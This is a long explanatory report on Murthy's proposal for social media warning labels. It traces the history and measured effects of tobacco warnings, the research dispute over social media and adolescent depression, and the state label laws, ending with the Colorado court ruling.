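# Surgeon General Murthy's call for tobacco-style warning labels, and its use as a model for AI chatbot disclosures

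## From cigarette packs to Murthy's proposal of June 2024

On 17 June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, asked Congress to require a warning label on social media platforms, and cited tobacco as evidence that such labels work. Such a label is a health warning, a message that the law requires a seller to display and that links the product to harm. Congress has not passed Murthy's proposal, but four states have passed versions of it. In 2025 California enacted SB 243, which requires notices on companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Some of those notices resemble a health warning, while others, such as a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, serve a different purpose. The cigarette label's usefulness as a model for any of them depends first on how it affected smokers, which is less clear than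 its fame suggests.

### What a Surgeon General can do alone

The President nominates the Surgeon General, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a four-year term. HHS, the federal health department, describes the job as giving Americans the best available scientific information through reports, calls to action and advisories. An advisory is a non-binding public statement about an urgent health problem, with recommendations. Murthy, who held the post under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Thirunarayanan in an interview for *India Currents* that the office "doesn't create laws or issue funding", though lawmakers use what it publishes.

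Murthy therefore could not require a label on social media without Congress, and nobody had yet introduced a bill in either chamber, as Barry (2024) reported in *Surgeon general issues an urgent call for warning labels on social media*. The same limit applied to alcohol. In January 2025 he issued an advisory on drinking and cancer, and the Consumer Federation of America's *U.S. Surgeon General Strikes Back* (2025) welcomed its request that Congress add a cancer warning to bottles. Only Congress can change the wording of the existing warning, the National Law Review pointed out, and it had not done so in nearly four decades.

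Advisories, by contrast, are easy to issue. The office issued one on children's screen time in May 2026, while the post of Surgeon General was vacant. John Torous, a psychiatrist quoted in The Star's *A vacant surgeon general's office issues a warning about screen time* (2026), thought the advisory was "a little too certain" about the evidence.

### The cigarette label

Cigarette packs have carried the words "Surgeon General's Warning" for about forty years, but Congress wrote the warnings, and the Surgeon General's office supplied the science. In 1957 Surgeon General Leroy Burney testified that heavy smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, according to FAMRI's *A History of Warning Labels and Packaging Policies*. In 1964 an advisory committee to Burney's successor concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Its report drew on more than 7,000 research articles, the magazine Proto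 reported in 2015. Legislators from tobacco states still objected, and one of them, Harold Cooley of North Carolina, proposed spending $5 million on further research to "dispel all the disquiet about smoking".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, acted before Congress did. It proposed a warning for packs and advertisements that called smoking dangerous and added, "It May Cause Death from Cancer and Other Diseases," as quoted by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. By June 1964, the FTC had softened its proposal slightly, letting manufacturers choose their own words if they made clear that smoking can lead to death, according to Friedman's history of the label. The industry still lobbied hard against it. Senator Warren Magnuson's bill of January 1965 required a warning but barred federal, state and local bodies from demanding any other,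 which removed a threat to the industry, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress.

Congress passed the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* in July 1965. From the start of 1966, every pack had to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The text no longer mentioned cancer or death. The act's stated aims were to inform the public and to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules. To serve the second aim, it prohibited any other mandatory health statement on packs. It also barred mandatory warnings in cigarette advertisements until July 1969.

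Congress later strengthened the warning twice. *Legislation*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list of federal tobacco laws, gives the 1969 text as "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined that Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health". In 1984, twenty years after the 1964 report, Congress replaced it with four rotating warnings on packs and in advertisements, which named particular harms. One of them was the first to use the word "causes". The amended *Federal Cigarette Labeling & Advertising Act* (2005) gives its text as "Smoking Causes Lung Cancer, Heart Disease, Emphysema, And May Complicate Pregnancy."

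A 2009 law also called for pictures. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the nine images the Food and Drug Administration had chosen, saying the agency had "not provided a shred of evidence" that pictures reduce smoking.

### What labels did to smokers

Researchers had by then published many experiments on warnings, but most showed people a label on a screen and asked how they felt, and very few followed what smokers did afterwards. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, tracked behaviour in a randomised trial of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. The smokers brought in their own cigarettes every week for four weeks, and staff put stickers on the packs. Half the participants got a picture of a smoking-related harm, with text, across the top half of the front and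 back. The rest got one of the existing text-only Surgeon General's warnings on the side.

In the picture group, 40% tried to quit for at least a day during the month, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week or more, compared with 3.8% of the text group. These differences are modest, but across the whole smoking population they would amount to a great many people. Smokers with pictures reported more fear, thought more about the harms of smoking and talked more about quitting, yet they did not rate their own likelihood of harm any higher. Both groups averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale. The pictures therefore do not seem to have worked by persuading smokers that cigarettes were more dangerous than they had thought.

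The trial has two limitations. The smokers reported their own quitting, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Everyone also had some kind of warning, so the trial compares large pictures with small print but doesn't compare small print with no warning, which is the comparison that matters most for a written notice on an app.

A second trial, from the University of California San Diego, had less favourable results. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) recruited 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit and had them buy their cigarettes from a study website for three months. One group received ordinary US packs, another received packs with graphic images licensed from Australia, including a gangrenous foot, and a third received drab, unbranded packs with only the standard US text warning.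 Participants answered questions by text message every day.

The graphic packs changed what smokers thought but had no detectable effect on their smoking. Compared with the ordinary packs, they lowered ratings of taste, satisfaction and relief from craving by almost half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread) and increased thoughts about quitting by slightly more than half a standard deviation. After three months, 5.5% of the graphic group had gone 30 days without a cigarette, against 4.7% of the ordinary group, a difference well within chance. Daily consumption fell by about two cigarettes in every group. Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, also showed no difference.

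The two results conflict less than they appear to. Brewer and colleagues enrolled smokers whether or not they planned to quit, and about a quarter had already tried to in the month before the trial. Strong and colleagues chose only smokers who did not plan to quit. Plausibly, a vivid label prompts some people who are already considering quitting to try, but not others. The San Diego trial was also small. The range of uncertainty around its quitting result includes an effect as large as the one in the earlier trial, and many participants kept buying a good part of their cigarettes elsewhere. It is therefore weak evidence that labels do nothing, and somewhat better evidence that smokers' attitudes can change without their habits changing.

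National data cover longer periods but give less clear evidence. Most of the studies reviewed in *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* were not randomised, and some found that warnings lose part of their effect as smokers get used to them. Brewer and colleagues add that governments tend to change several tobacco policies at once, so nobody can clearly attribute a fall in smoking to the label. For example, the 1969 US act that strengthened the label also banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1987 and on most others in 1989, and in 1992 it pressed the states to restrict sales to minors. Federal and state taxes raised the price of cigarettes throughout this period. There is no good reason to think that the label, though the most visible of these measures, caused most of the fall in smoking.

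The warning also helped manufacturers. A company facing a lawsuit could argue that the smoker had read the pack and accepted the risk. The ban on additional warnings gave companies further protection. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the 1969 act blocked claims that a company's later advertising should have contained fuller warnings, although smokers could still sue for fraud or breach of an express promise. A required warning can thus limit how much a company has to tell its customers.

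### Murthy's argument

In May 2023, about a year before he proposed a warning label, Murthy issued an advisory titled *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*. Its main conclusion was that there was not yet enough evidence to determine whether social media is sufficiently safe for children and adolescents. He listed signs of harm as well as benefits, such as the 58% of adolescents who said social media helped them feel more accepted. He acknowledged that most of the research was correlational and that the influence might run in both directions.

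Murthy argued that the United States often takes a "safety-first approach" to toys, cars and medicines, under which a product must meet a basic threshold of safety and protections apply until rigorous evidence shows that it does. He wanted the same burden of proof for social media. His recommendations to policymakers covered safety standards, children's privacy, age minimums and researchers' access to company data, but did not include a warning label.

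The label arrived thirteen months later, in an essay for the *New York Times*, *Why I'm calling for a Warning Label on Social Media Platforms* (2024). Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. The mental health crisis among young people is an emergency, and social media is an important contributor to it.
2. In an emergency "you don't have the luxury to wait for perfect information". You weigh the facts you have and act quickly.
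3. Warning labels can raise awareness and change behaviour, as tobacco studies show.
4. Congress should therefore require a Surgeon General's label on social media platforms.

For the first step, Murthy cited a finding from a single cohort study that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media have double the risk of anxiety and depression symptoms. He added that average daily use was 4.8 hours. He also wrote that nearly half of adolescents say social media makes them feel worse about their bodies. In the survey cited in his advisory, 46% said it made them feel worse, 40% said neither better nor worse, and 14% said better.

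The second step is a rule of medical practice, and it is sensible when the treatment is cheap and likely to help. It gives a doctor reason to act when the size of the harm is uncertain, but less reason to act when the remedy is uncertain, because a doctor who must act quickly still needs some reason to think the drug works.

Murthy gave two reasons for thinking that this label would work. The first was tobacco labels, which, as described above, have real but modest effects, mostly from large pictures and on adults who smoke. The second was a survey of Latino parents, 76% of whom said that a Surgeon General's warning would prompt them to limit or monitor their children's social media use. These parents were predicting their own behavior. The survey did not measure what they would do once the label had been on the screen for a month, or what their children would do.

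Murthy's proposed label would state that social media "is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents". He described its purpose as reminding families that social media "has not been proved safe". The first statement reports an observed correlation, while the second reports a lack of proof, which would be true of nearly any new product. Neither is a claim that social media causes the harm, whereas the 1984 cigarette warnings stated that smoking causes lung cancer. The proposal is closer in strength to the 1965 wording, "may be hazardous", although that wording was backed by the 1964 report's finding of causation.

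Toward the end of the essay, Murthy asked why the country had failed to respond to social media as it responds to unsafe cars, planes and food. Lawmakers had demanded seatbelts, airbags and crash tests. Regulators had grounded about 170 planes in January 2024 after a door plug came off a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight, and a month later a listeria outbreak that killed two people led to a large recall of dairy products. Each of these responses changed the product or took it out of service rather than labeling it, so the comparison supports Murthy's other proposals more than it supports a warning label.

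Murthy wrote that a warning label "would not, on its own, make social media safe" and that the measures in his earlier advisory "remain the priority". He wanted Congress to protect young people from online abuse and from violent and sexual content in their feeds, to stop platforms from collecting children's sensitive data, and to restrict push notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll. He also wanted companies to be required to share their data on health effects and allow independent safety audits. He asked schools to keep lessons and social time free of phones, and parents to keep their children off social media until after middle school.

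The proposal makes two separate claims, that social media harms adolescents and that a label would reduce the harm, and the first can be true without the second. Smoking kills, yet in the San Diego trial a picture of gangrene did not change how much people smoked. Doubts about a label are therefore not evidence that the product is safe. Much of the early scepticism about Murthy's idea concerned the label rather than the harm. In *Social Media Should Come With a Warning, Says U.S. Surgeon General*, Prothero (2024) reports that a school superintendent whose district was suing the social media companies was unsure that a label would make a difference. A student, Anjali Verma, called it "a small step", but thought it might work as an app on her phone did, by making her stop for a breath before she opened social media. Tobacco trials do not test that mechanism, which is different from informing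 people of a risk.

In May 2025, after Murthy had left office, *Former Surgeon General Warns Social Media Is Harming Children's Health* (Edwards, 2025) reported that he was again urging Congress to require the labels and that he compared the status quo to putting children in cars without seatbelts.

Murthy has also raised concerns about AI that might seem to call for a warning label, but he is not known to have publicly proposed one for chatbots. He told Thirunarayanan that AI might at times serve as a "social coach" but should never replace people, and that society should set boundaries on its use. In an interview for WBUR's *Former Surgeon General Vivek Murthy* (2026), he warned of a future in which "our friends have been replaced by machines", which he said was already starting to happen. He then suggested places for people to gather, better transportation, changes in workplaces and schools,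 five minutes a day spent reaching out to someone, and hours without devices.

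## The dispute over harm to adolescents, 2019 to 2026

Murthy's case for harm relied heavily on one claim, that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media have double the risk of anxiety and depression symptoms. The figure comes from *Associations Between Time Spent Using Social Media and Internalizing and Externalizing Problems* (Riehm, Feder and colleagues, 2019). The study is careful, but it found a doubled risk for a narrower outcome than Murthy's summary suggests.

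### The three-hour study

Riehm and colleagues studied 6,595 Americans from a national tobacco survey, which interviewed the same young people three times, roughly a year apart. They were 12 to 15 at the first interview. At the second, they estimated how long they spent on social media on a typical day. At the third, they answered a short questionnaire about the past year, which screened for problems but did not diagnose disorders. It covered "internalising" problems, such as low mood and anxiety, and "externalising" problems, such as fighting and trouble paying attention.

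At the third interview, 59% of the sample had few or no problems, 9% had internalising problems only, 14% had externalising problems only, and 18% had both. The researchers compared heavier users with adolescents who did not use social media, adjusting for background characteristics and earlier mental health problems. Adolescents who spent three to six hours a day on social media had about double the risk of having both kinds of problem (relative risk 2.01, with an uncertainty range of 1.51 to 2.66). For internalising problems alone, which are closer to what most people mean by anxiety and depression, the relative risk was 1.60 (1.11 to 2.31). Above six hours, the relative risk was 2.44 for both kinds of problem and 1.78 for internalising problems alone.

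The study's figure of 2.01 compares a ratio between heavy users and non-users. The ratio is the number of adolescents with both kinds of problem divided by the number with few or none, so 2.01 does not mean that the chance of having both doubled. As an invented example, suppose that among 100 non-users, 12 have both kinds of problem, 20 have one kind and 68 have few or none. Doubling the ratio of 12 to 68, and leaving the rest alone, gives about 21 heavy users in 100 with both kinds. That is nine more than among non-users, which would be a serious harm across a whole country if social media caused it.

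The relative risks for smoking and lung cancer are much larger. The 1964 Surgeon General's report put the risk for average male smokers at nine to ten times that of non-smokers, and the risk for heavy smokers at 20 times or more. But lung cancer is rare among non-smokers and low mood is common among teenagers, so a doubling in the rate of low mood could affect more people.

The gap matters more for how confident researchers can be about the cause. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that a hidden trait could explain a ninefold risk only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Nobody found such a trait. A hidden trait could explain a doubled risk if it were only twice as common among heavy users of social media as among other adolescents, provided its own effect was strong enough. Loneliness and trouble at home are plausible candidates,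 and researchers can adjust only for the traits they measured.

### Which comes first

Unhappy adolescents may also spend more time online. The psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) raised this objection in *The great rewiring*, a review of *The Anxious Generation*, the book in which Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Where studies did find a link over time, it suggested to her that young people who already had problems used the platforms more, or differently. Odgers still wanted considerable reforms to the platforms, but she worried that blaming them for an epidemic of mental illness would distract from its real causes.

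In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch answered that the three studies Odgers cited do not support her. They wrote that one never measured time on social media, another combined social media with other screen use and found no path from distress to later use, and the third found such a path only in girls, along with some evidence for the opposite direction. If they read the studies correctly, Odgers's claim was too strong, but that does not establish their own claim, since influence in both directions and a shared cause remain possible.

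Newer studies that follow children over time tend to find that social media use precedes symptoms of depression and anxiety, though not all do. Haidt and Rausch point to two analyses of a large American study of brain development. One found that increases in social media use predicted later increases in depression, and the other found that earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. Haidt and Rausch also acknowledge a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues that found no effect of earlier use on later symptoms in either boys or girls, and they have asked for its data.

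The broadest synthesis, *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, March 2026), combined results from up to 153 studies that followed children over time. Social media use correlated with later depression at r = 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The uncertainty range was 0.06 to 0.12, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The link was stronger at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11, and it remained when the researchers included only the studies they rated good.

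However, only about 21% of the results adjusted for how the child was doing at the start. Without that adjustment, a girl who is depressed and online a lot in both years adds to the correlation, even if neither affected the other. The link also weakened with time, from 0.12 in follow-ups of up to a year to 0.03 in those longer than three years. Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist often counted among the sceptics, welcomed the synthesis in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis* (2026). She thought it strengthened the case that social media might cause harm, but did not prove it.

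### Whether a small effect matters

A correlation of 0.09 is small. It means that social media use statistically accounts for about 0.8% of the variation in depression (0.09 squared). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 adolescents in the heavier-using half would fall in the more depressed half, compared with 47 of every 100 in the lighter-using half. The psychologist Chris Ferguson told the Science Media Centre that screen time might predict "barely 1% or less" of mental health outcomes, and that even this could be an artefact of weak methods.

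Orben and Andrew Przybylski had published an even lower, much-cited estimate in 2019. They analysed three large surveys and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescent wellbeing, which they considered too little to warrant a change in policy.

Haidt and Rausch reply that such figures come from "blending". The 2019 analysis covered all digital media, both sexes, and a measure of wellbeing that included whether a child shares treats. When Haidt and others reanalysed the data for only social media and internalising symptoms, the typical association was about 0.20 for girls and 0.04 for boys. Another review, by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with overall wellbeing, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. The objection is a good one, because a platform could make girls anxious without affecting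 other parts of a broad wellbeing measure. However, narrowing the analysis also gives researchers many ways to choose which data to analyse, and an association of 0.20 still accounts for only 4% of the variation in girls' symptoms.

Haidt and Rausch's most striking comparison uses a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds. Girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to meet the study's criteria for depression as girls who spent less than one hour. The ratio was 2.45 for short sleep and 1.22 for poverty. But Haidt and Rausch calculated these ratios from the share of girls with depression in each group, without adjusting for other factors, so a girl who stays up late on her phone may count towards both the social media and sleep figures.

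Haidt and Rausch make a stronger argument when they say that small average shifts matter at the extremes. If scores on a wellbeing scale follow a bell curve with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, about 7.7% of people score below 41, which suggests depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in wellbeing that Haidt and Rausch cite from experiments, that share would fall to about 5.0%, a drop of roughly a third. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the most depressed people gain as much as everyone else and that the gain lasts, and nobody has shown either. Other influences are also larger. Across 47 countries, according to the World Happiness Report (2026), moving from low to high school belonging raises girls' life satisfaction six times as much as moving from high to low social media use.

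Averages may also hide opposite effects on different people. The World Happiness Report also covers a survey of more than 270,000 15- and 16-year-olds, in which girls who used social media for less than an hour a day had the highest average life satisfaction. But the heaviest users were more likely than light users to report very low satisfaction and also more likely to report complete satisfaction. This pattern was clearest among boys. Non-users were also more likely than light users to report either extreme, which makes them an odd baseline, but Riehm and colleagues used them as one.

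Much of this research relies on adolescents' estimates of their own screen time, which are inaccurate. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, compared these estimates with phone logs. The association between screen time and behaviour problems was 0.12 using the estimates and 0.07 using the logs. Inaccurate estimates do not always inflate the association, though. Teague and colleagues found that the link between social media and poorer "positive development" was stronger in studies that used device records.

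### Experiments in giving it up

Researchers can separate cause from correlation by asking a random half of a group to use less social media and seeing whether they feel better. Ferguson pooled 27 such studies in 2025. He measured the effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small. He found an effect of 0.088, with a range of uncertainty from −0.018 to 0.197. Because that range includes zero, he concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that cutting back would improve adolescents' mental health.

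Haidt and Rausch recount that critics reanalysed the same data by length of experiment. In experiments shorter than a week, people who gave up social media felt worse (−0.175), perhaps because they missed it. In those longer than a week, they felt better (0.156). A split made after the result is known deserves some suspicion, but a separate analysis by Burnell and colleagues also found benefits. Across 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants, depression improved by 0.19, anxiety by 0.28 and wellbeing by 0.22. In one trial, 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either cut down to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual. Those who cut down ended up less depressed and less anxious, and slept better.

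Meta ran its own experiment in 2020, and it became public through a lawsuit in November 2025. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by bad press about the company. Meta had an interest in dismissing them, but the objection applies to all these trials, because participants know whether they have quit, they rate their own mood, and many have heard that quitting will do them good.

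The trials may also understate the effect, because someone who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online. Experiments on scattered individuals cannot measure what happens when a whole school quits together. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for a month, and the averages were $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the question assumed that most other students on campus would quit too, the average fell below zero, which means that students would have paid for it to happen.

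A more basic problem is that the positive results come largely from students and other young adults, and a 13-year-old might benefit more than they did, or less. A review led by Orben for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found no experiments that reduced social media time among healthy adolescents and measured their mental health, according to DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026).

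Natural experiments fill part of this gap. Researchers in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States compared places that got fast internet earlier with places that got it later, and found that young people's mental health worsened after it arrived, especially among girls and young women. Fast internet also brought games, pornography and streaming, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of social media. A study of Facebook's staged arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 can isolate the effect of one platform, and it found that symptoms of mental illness rose soon after Facebook reached a campus. However, it covers only college students, who were using Facebook as a website before the smartphone app existed.

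### What the expert reviews concluded

Six months before Murthy's essay, the National Academies, which Congress chartered to advise on science, published a review. *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) reports that the published studies did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the whole population. The committee thought that the mix of risks, benefits and negligible effects varied from one adolescent to another. It still called for action, and Lowry (2023), in *To Minimize Harms and Maximize Benefits of Social Media to Adolescent Health*, lists nearly a dozen recommendations, including industry standards for design, transparency and data use.

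Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the National Academies report's population-level conclusion to the Senate in 2024. Haidt and Rausch object that it answers the wrong question. They separate the hard historical question of whether social media caused the rise in teenage depression after 2010 from the question of whether the product is safe for a 13-year-old today. The same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals. Haidt and Rausch are right about the distinction, but the population-level finding is still relevant to a label, since a label is meant for everyone.

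The Surgeon General's 2023 advisory and the National Academies report differed more in tone than in the kind of evidence they cited. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared the two, along with advisories from the American Psychological Association. The documents cited 617 different journal articles, and all three sources had only four in common. The types of study were similar, however. Of the 355 articles mainly about social media, about 17% used methods that could plausibly support causal claims. The share was higher for the Surgeon General (31%) than for the National Academies (15%), but the difference was not statistically significant. An AI system classified the articles from their abstracts, so the percentages are approximate.

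By March 2026 the two sides disagreed less than their headlines suggested. Orben's DSIT review found a "small but consistent correlation" between time on social media and poorer mental health, and some evidence that increased use precedes the poorer mental health. It rated only one of the seven earlier reviews it examined as high quality, and found no reviews on AI chat applications. Odgers and Haidt both want platforms to change, but they still disagree about how much of the correlation is causal and whether governments should keep young adolescents off social media. Better evidence may come from a trial in Bradford, England, co-led by Orben, in which researchers are asking participants to cut back on social media, and from the evaluation of Australia's minimum age of 16, in force since December 2025.

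### What a label could truthfully say

Congress does not have to settle that dispute to require a label, because neither "associated with significant mental health harms" nor "not been proved safe", the two phrases Murthy used, is a claim that social media causes harm.

The association is real, at least on the evidence of Teague and colleagues and of Orben's review, though Ferguson would say it may be noise. The word "significant" is more of a problem. Statisticians use it for a result that is unlikely to be due to chance, which is fair here, but a parent would read it as "large", and a correlation of 0.09 is not large. Many parents would also take "associated with" to mean "causes", particularly in a warning that carries the Surgeon General's name and resembles the one on cigarettes.

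The case for the "not proved safe" position depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide as a civil jury would, on the balance of probabilities. They argue that wrongly concluding that social media is dangerous would make children wait a few years for an account, while wrongly concluding that it is safe would let millions suffer. A label is less restrictive than a ban, so by this reasoning it should need less evidence.

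Critics answer that mistaken warnings can also do harm. Ferguson fears restrictive parenting and censorship that "may cause more harm than good". Linda Charmaraman, who runs a research lab on young people and media at Wellesley, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Science doesn’t yet support broad restrictions on teens’ access to social media* (2023) that sweeping limits should wait for more conclusive evidence about adolescents in particular. She was speaking of limits on access, which a label does not impose. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that governments must often act before the evidence is complete, but they want official bodies to describe that evidence faithfully. They fault the 2023 advisory, for example, for citing a study on the dangers of self-harm content online without mentioning that it also found users supporting one another and suggesting treatment.

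By that standard, both of Murthy's phrases are literally defensible but leave out too much. A company cannot meet the test implied by "not proved safe" unless someone specifies what would count as proof. A more faithful label would state that adolescents who use social media heavily report somewhat more depression, and that researchers do not know how much of the difference social media causes. Such a label might not persuade many teenagers to use social media less.

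A warning about direct harms would be easier to defend. In an internal Instagram survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents experience such harms every year. A label could list these harms without addressing what causes depression.

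## State warning laws and the courts, 2024 to 2026

Colorado, Minnesota, California and New York have passed laws requiring social media platforms to show a health warning or notice. None of the laws requires a label about direct harms such as unwanted sexual advances. NetChoice, a trade group that represents Meta, Google and Amazon, has challenged all four laws in federal court.

Three of the four laws came after Murthy's essay of June 2024. Colorado's legislature had passed the fourth, HB 24-1136, by the time it adjourned for the year on 8 May, almost six weeks before the essay appeared. Ratnam (2026), in *State Mandated Social Media Warning Labels Open New Front*, traces all four laws to the essay, which cannot be right for Colorado. Murthy's 2023 advisory may have influenced the Colorado bill, but it did not propose a label.

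The idea has stalled in Congress. A bipartisan group of 42 state attorneys general petitioned for a federal warning after Murthy's essay, according to Stanford's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use*. Senators Katie Britt, a Republican, and John Fetterman, a Democrat, proposed the Stop the Scroll Act, which would require a pop-up each time a user opened an app, to stay until the user acknowledged it. The bill failed in one Congress and was reintroduced by the senators in the next. In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced 18 bills on children's online safety, but the Stop the Scroll Act was not among them, Ratnam reports. Democrats objected that the package would override state laws, as the 1965 cigarette act had done.

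### Four laws compared

The laws differ most in who sees the warning and who writes it.

| Law | Who sees it | When, and for how long | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1136 | Users who say they are under 18 | After an hour's use in a day, or between 10pm and 6am; then at least every 30 minutes. No minimum display time | The platform's own, with support from published research |
| Minnesota HF 2 | All users, including adults | At login, until the user acknowledges it | State-approved, but not fixed in the statute |
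| California AB 56 | Users under 17, by Ratnam's account | On first use each day, for 10 seconds unless dismissed; after three hours, for 30 seconds with no way to dismiss it; then every hour | Fixed in the statute |
| New York S4505 | Young users | On first use of features such as infinite scroll or autoplay, then at intervals | State-approved, but not fixed in the statute |

Colorado lets a platform design its own notice instead of using the state's pop-up, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). State standards are supposed to guide that design, but Colorado had not published them as of November 2025. Either notice must help young users understand how social media affects the developing brain and their health. Each violation can cost a platform up to $20,000, and each affected user counts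 as a separate violation.

California prescribes the warning's wording. The text attributes the warning to the Surgeon General and says that social media "may have benefits for some young users" but "is associated with significant mental health harms" and "has not been proven safe" for the young. The last two phrases are Murthy's, almost word for word. The daily warning fills at least a quarter of the screen, and the one after three hours fills three quarters.

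Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored the California bill, defended it to Ratnam with Murthy's figures on heavy use. The bill's three-hour trigger applies to each app separately, but Riehm and colleagues, whose research is behind it, asked adolescents about their total time on social media. A 15-year-old who splits Murthy's average of 4.8 hours a day equally among TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat spends 1.6 hours on each and never sees the large warning.

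### When a state may force a company to warn

The First Amendment restricts both censorship and compelled speech, which is speech the government forces a private party to make. When a company challenges a state law that requires it to carry a message, the court first decides how strict a test to apply, and that choice often determines the outcome.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would achieve it, and few laws survive. Commercial speech, which in the narrowest definition only proposes a transaction, gets less protection. Most laws on commercial speech face an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

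Required commercial disclosures face a still easier test if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They need only be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court created this test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Court let Ohio require the missing information. One appeals court has defined "uncontroversial" to mean that the statement is not subject to good-faith scientific dispute or part of an ongoing political or moral debate.

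Rulings on graphic cigarette warnings have depended heavily on which legal test the court applied. In 2012 an appeals court rejected the Food and Drug Administration's nine images. It thought they were meant to provoke emotion and were not purely factual, so it used the intermediate test and asked for evidence that they would reduce smoking. The agency designed new images, and in March 2024 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, found them factual and uncontroversial under Zauderer. The judges held that the tobacco companies' objections did not make the warnings controversial, because if "mere dislike sufficed, the government could never compel any disclosure". A Texas judge postponed the images again in January 2025, but on the ground that the agency had exceeded its powers under the statute.

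Earlier in March 2024, the Fifth Circuit had blocked health warnings that Texas required on pornography sites. It treated the warnings as commercial speech but found the harms they described too disputed. Social media's association with depression has better support than many of the claims in the Texas warnings, but far less than the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Wendy Parmet, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Ratnam that states would probably have to show that overuse harms mental health, as tobacco's opponents had to show that smoking causes cancer. She added that this is harder for a product whose algorithms change every week.

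### The Colorado case

On 6 November 2025, Judge William Martínez issued a preliminary injunction blocking Colorado's law, which was due to take effect on 1 January. He thought NetChoice was likely to win but had not made a final ruling.

Martínez first concluded that the message platforms would have to carry was not commercial speech. He reasoned that it did far more than propose a transaction, because companies would have to give an opinion on how social media affects minors' health. He also found that the message was not an advertisement, that it concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and that companies had no financial motive to carry it. Because the Zauderer test covers only commercial disclosures, strict scrutiny applied. The law professor Goldman (2025), in *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional*, treats that classification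 as the step that decided the case.

Martínez accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people about the risks of excessive use. But the state could have informed them itself or offered platforms incentives to do so voluntarily, and the same act already set up a bank of educational material. Colorado's lawyers answered that lessons at school are no substitute for an on-screen notice during use. This is a reasonable point, similar to the argument for printing warnings on cigarette packs. Martínez replied that the state had produced no evidence that its message would work better coming from a platform, and that a marginal gain would not be enough anyway.

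The scientific dispute therefore had little effect on the result. Martínez did not decide whether the required information would be factual and uncontroversial, and under his reasoning even a notice backed by excellent evidence would probably have failed.

The weak point in the ruling is its definition of commercial speech, because a cigarette warning is not an advertisement either, and no tobacco company profits from printing one. Colorado argued similarly on appeal that NetChoice's approach would put every product safety warning outside commercial speech. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia supported Colorado. MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups opposed Colorado and called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial". NetChoice compared the law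 to compulsory warnings before films and on book jackets, according to MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026).

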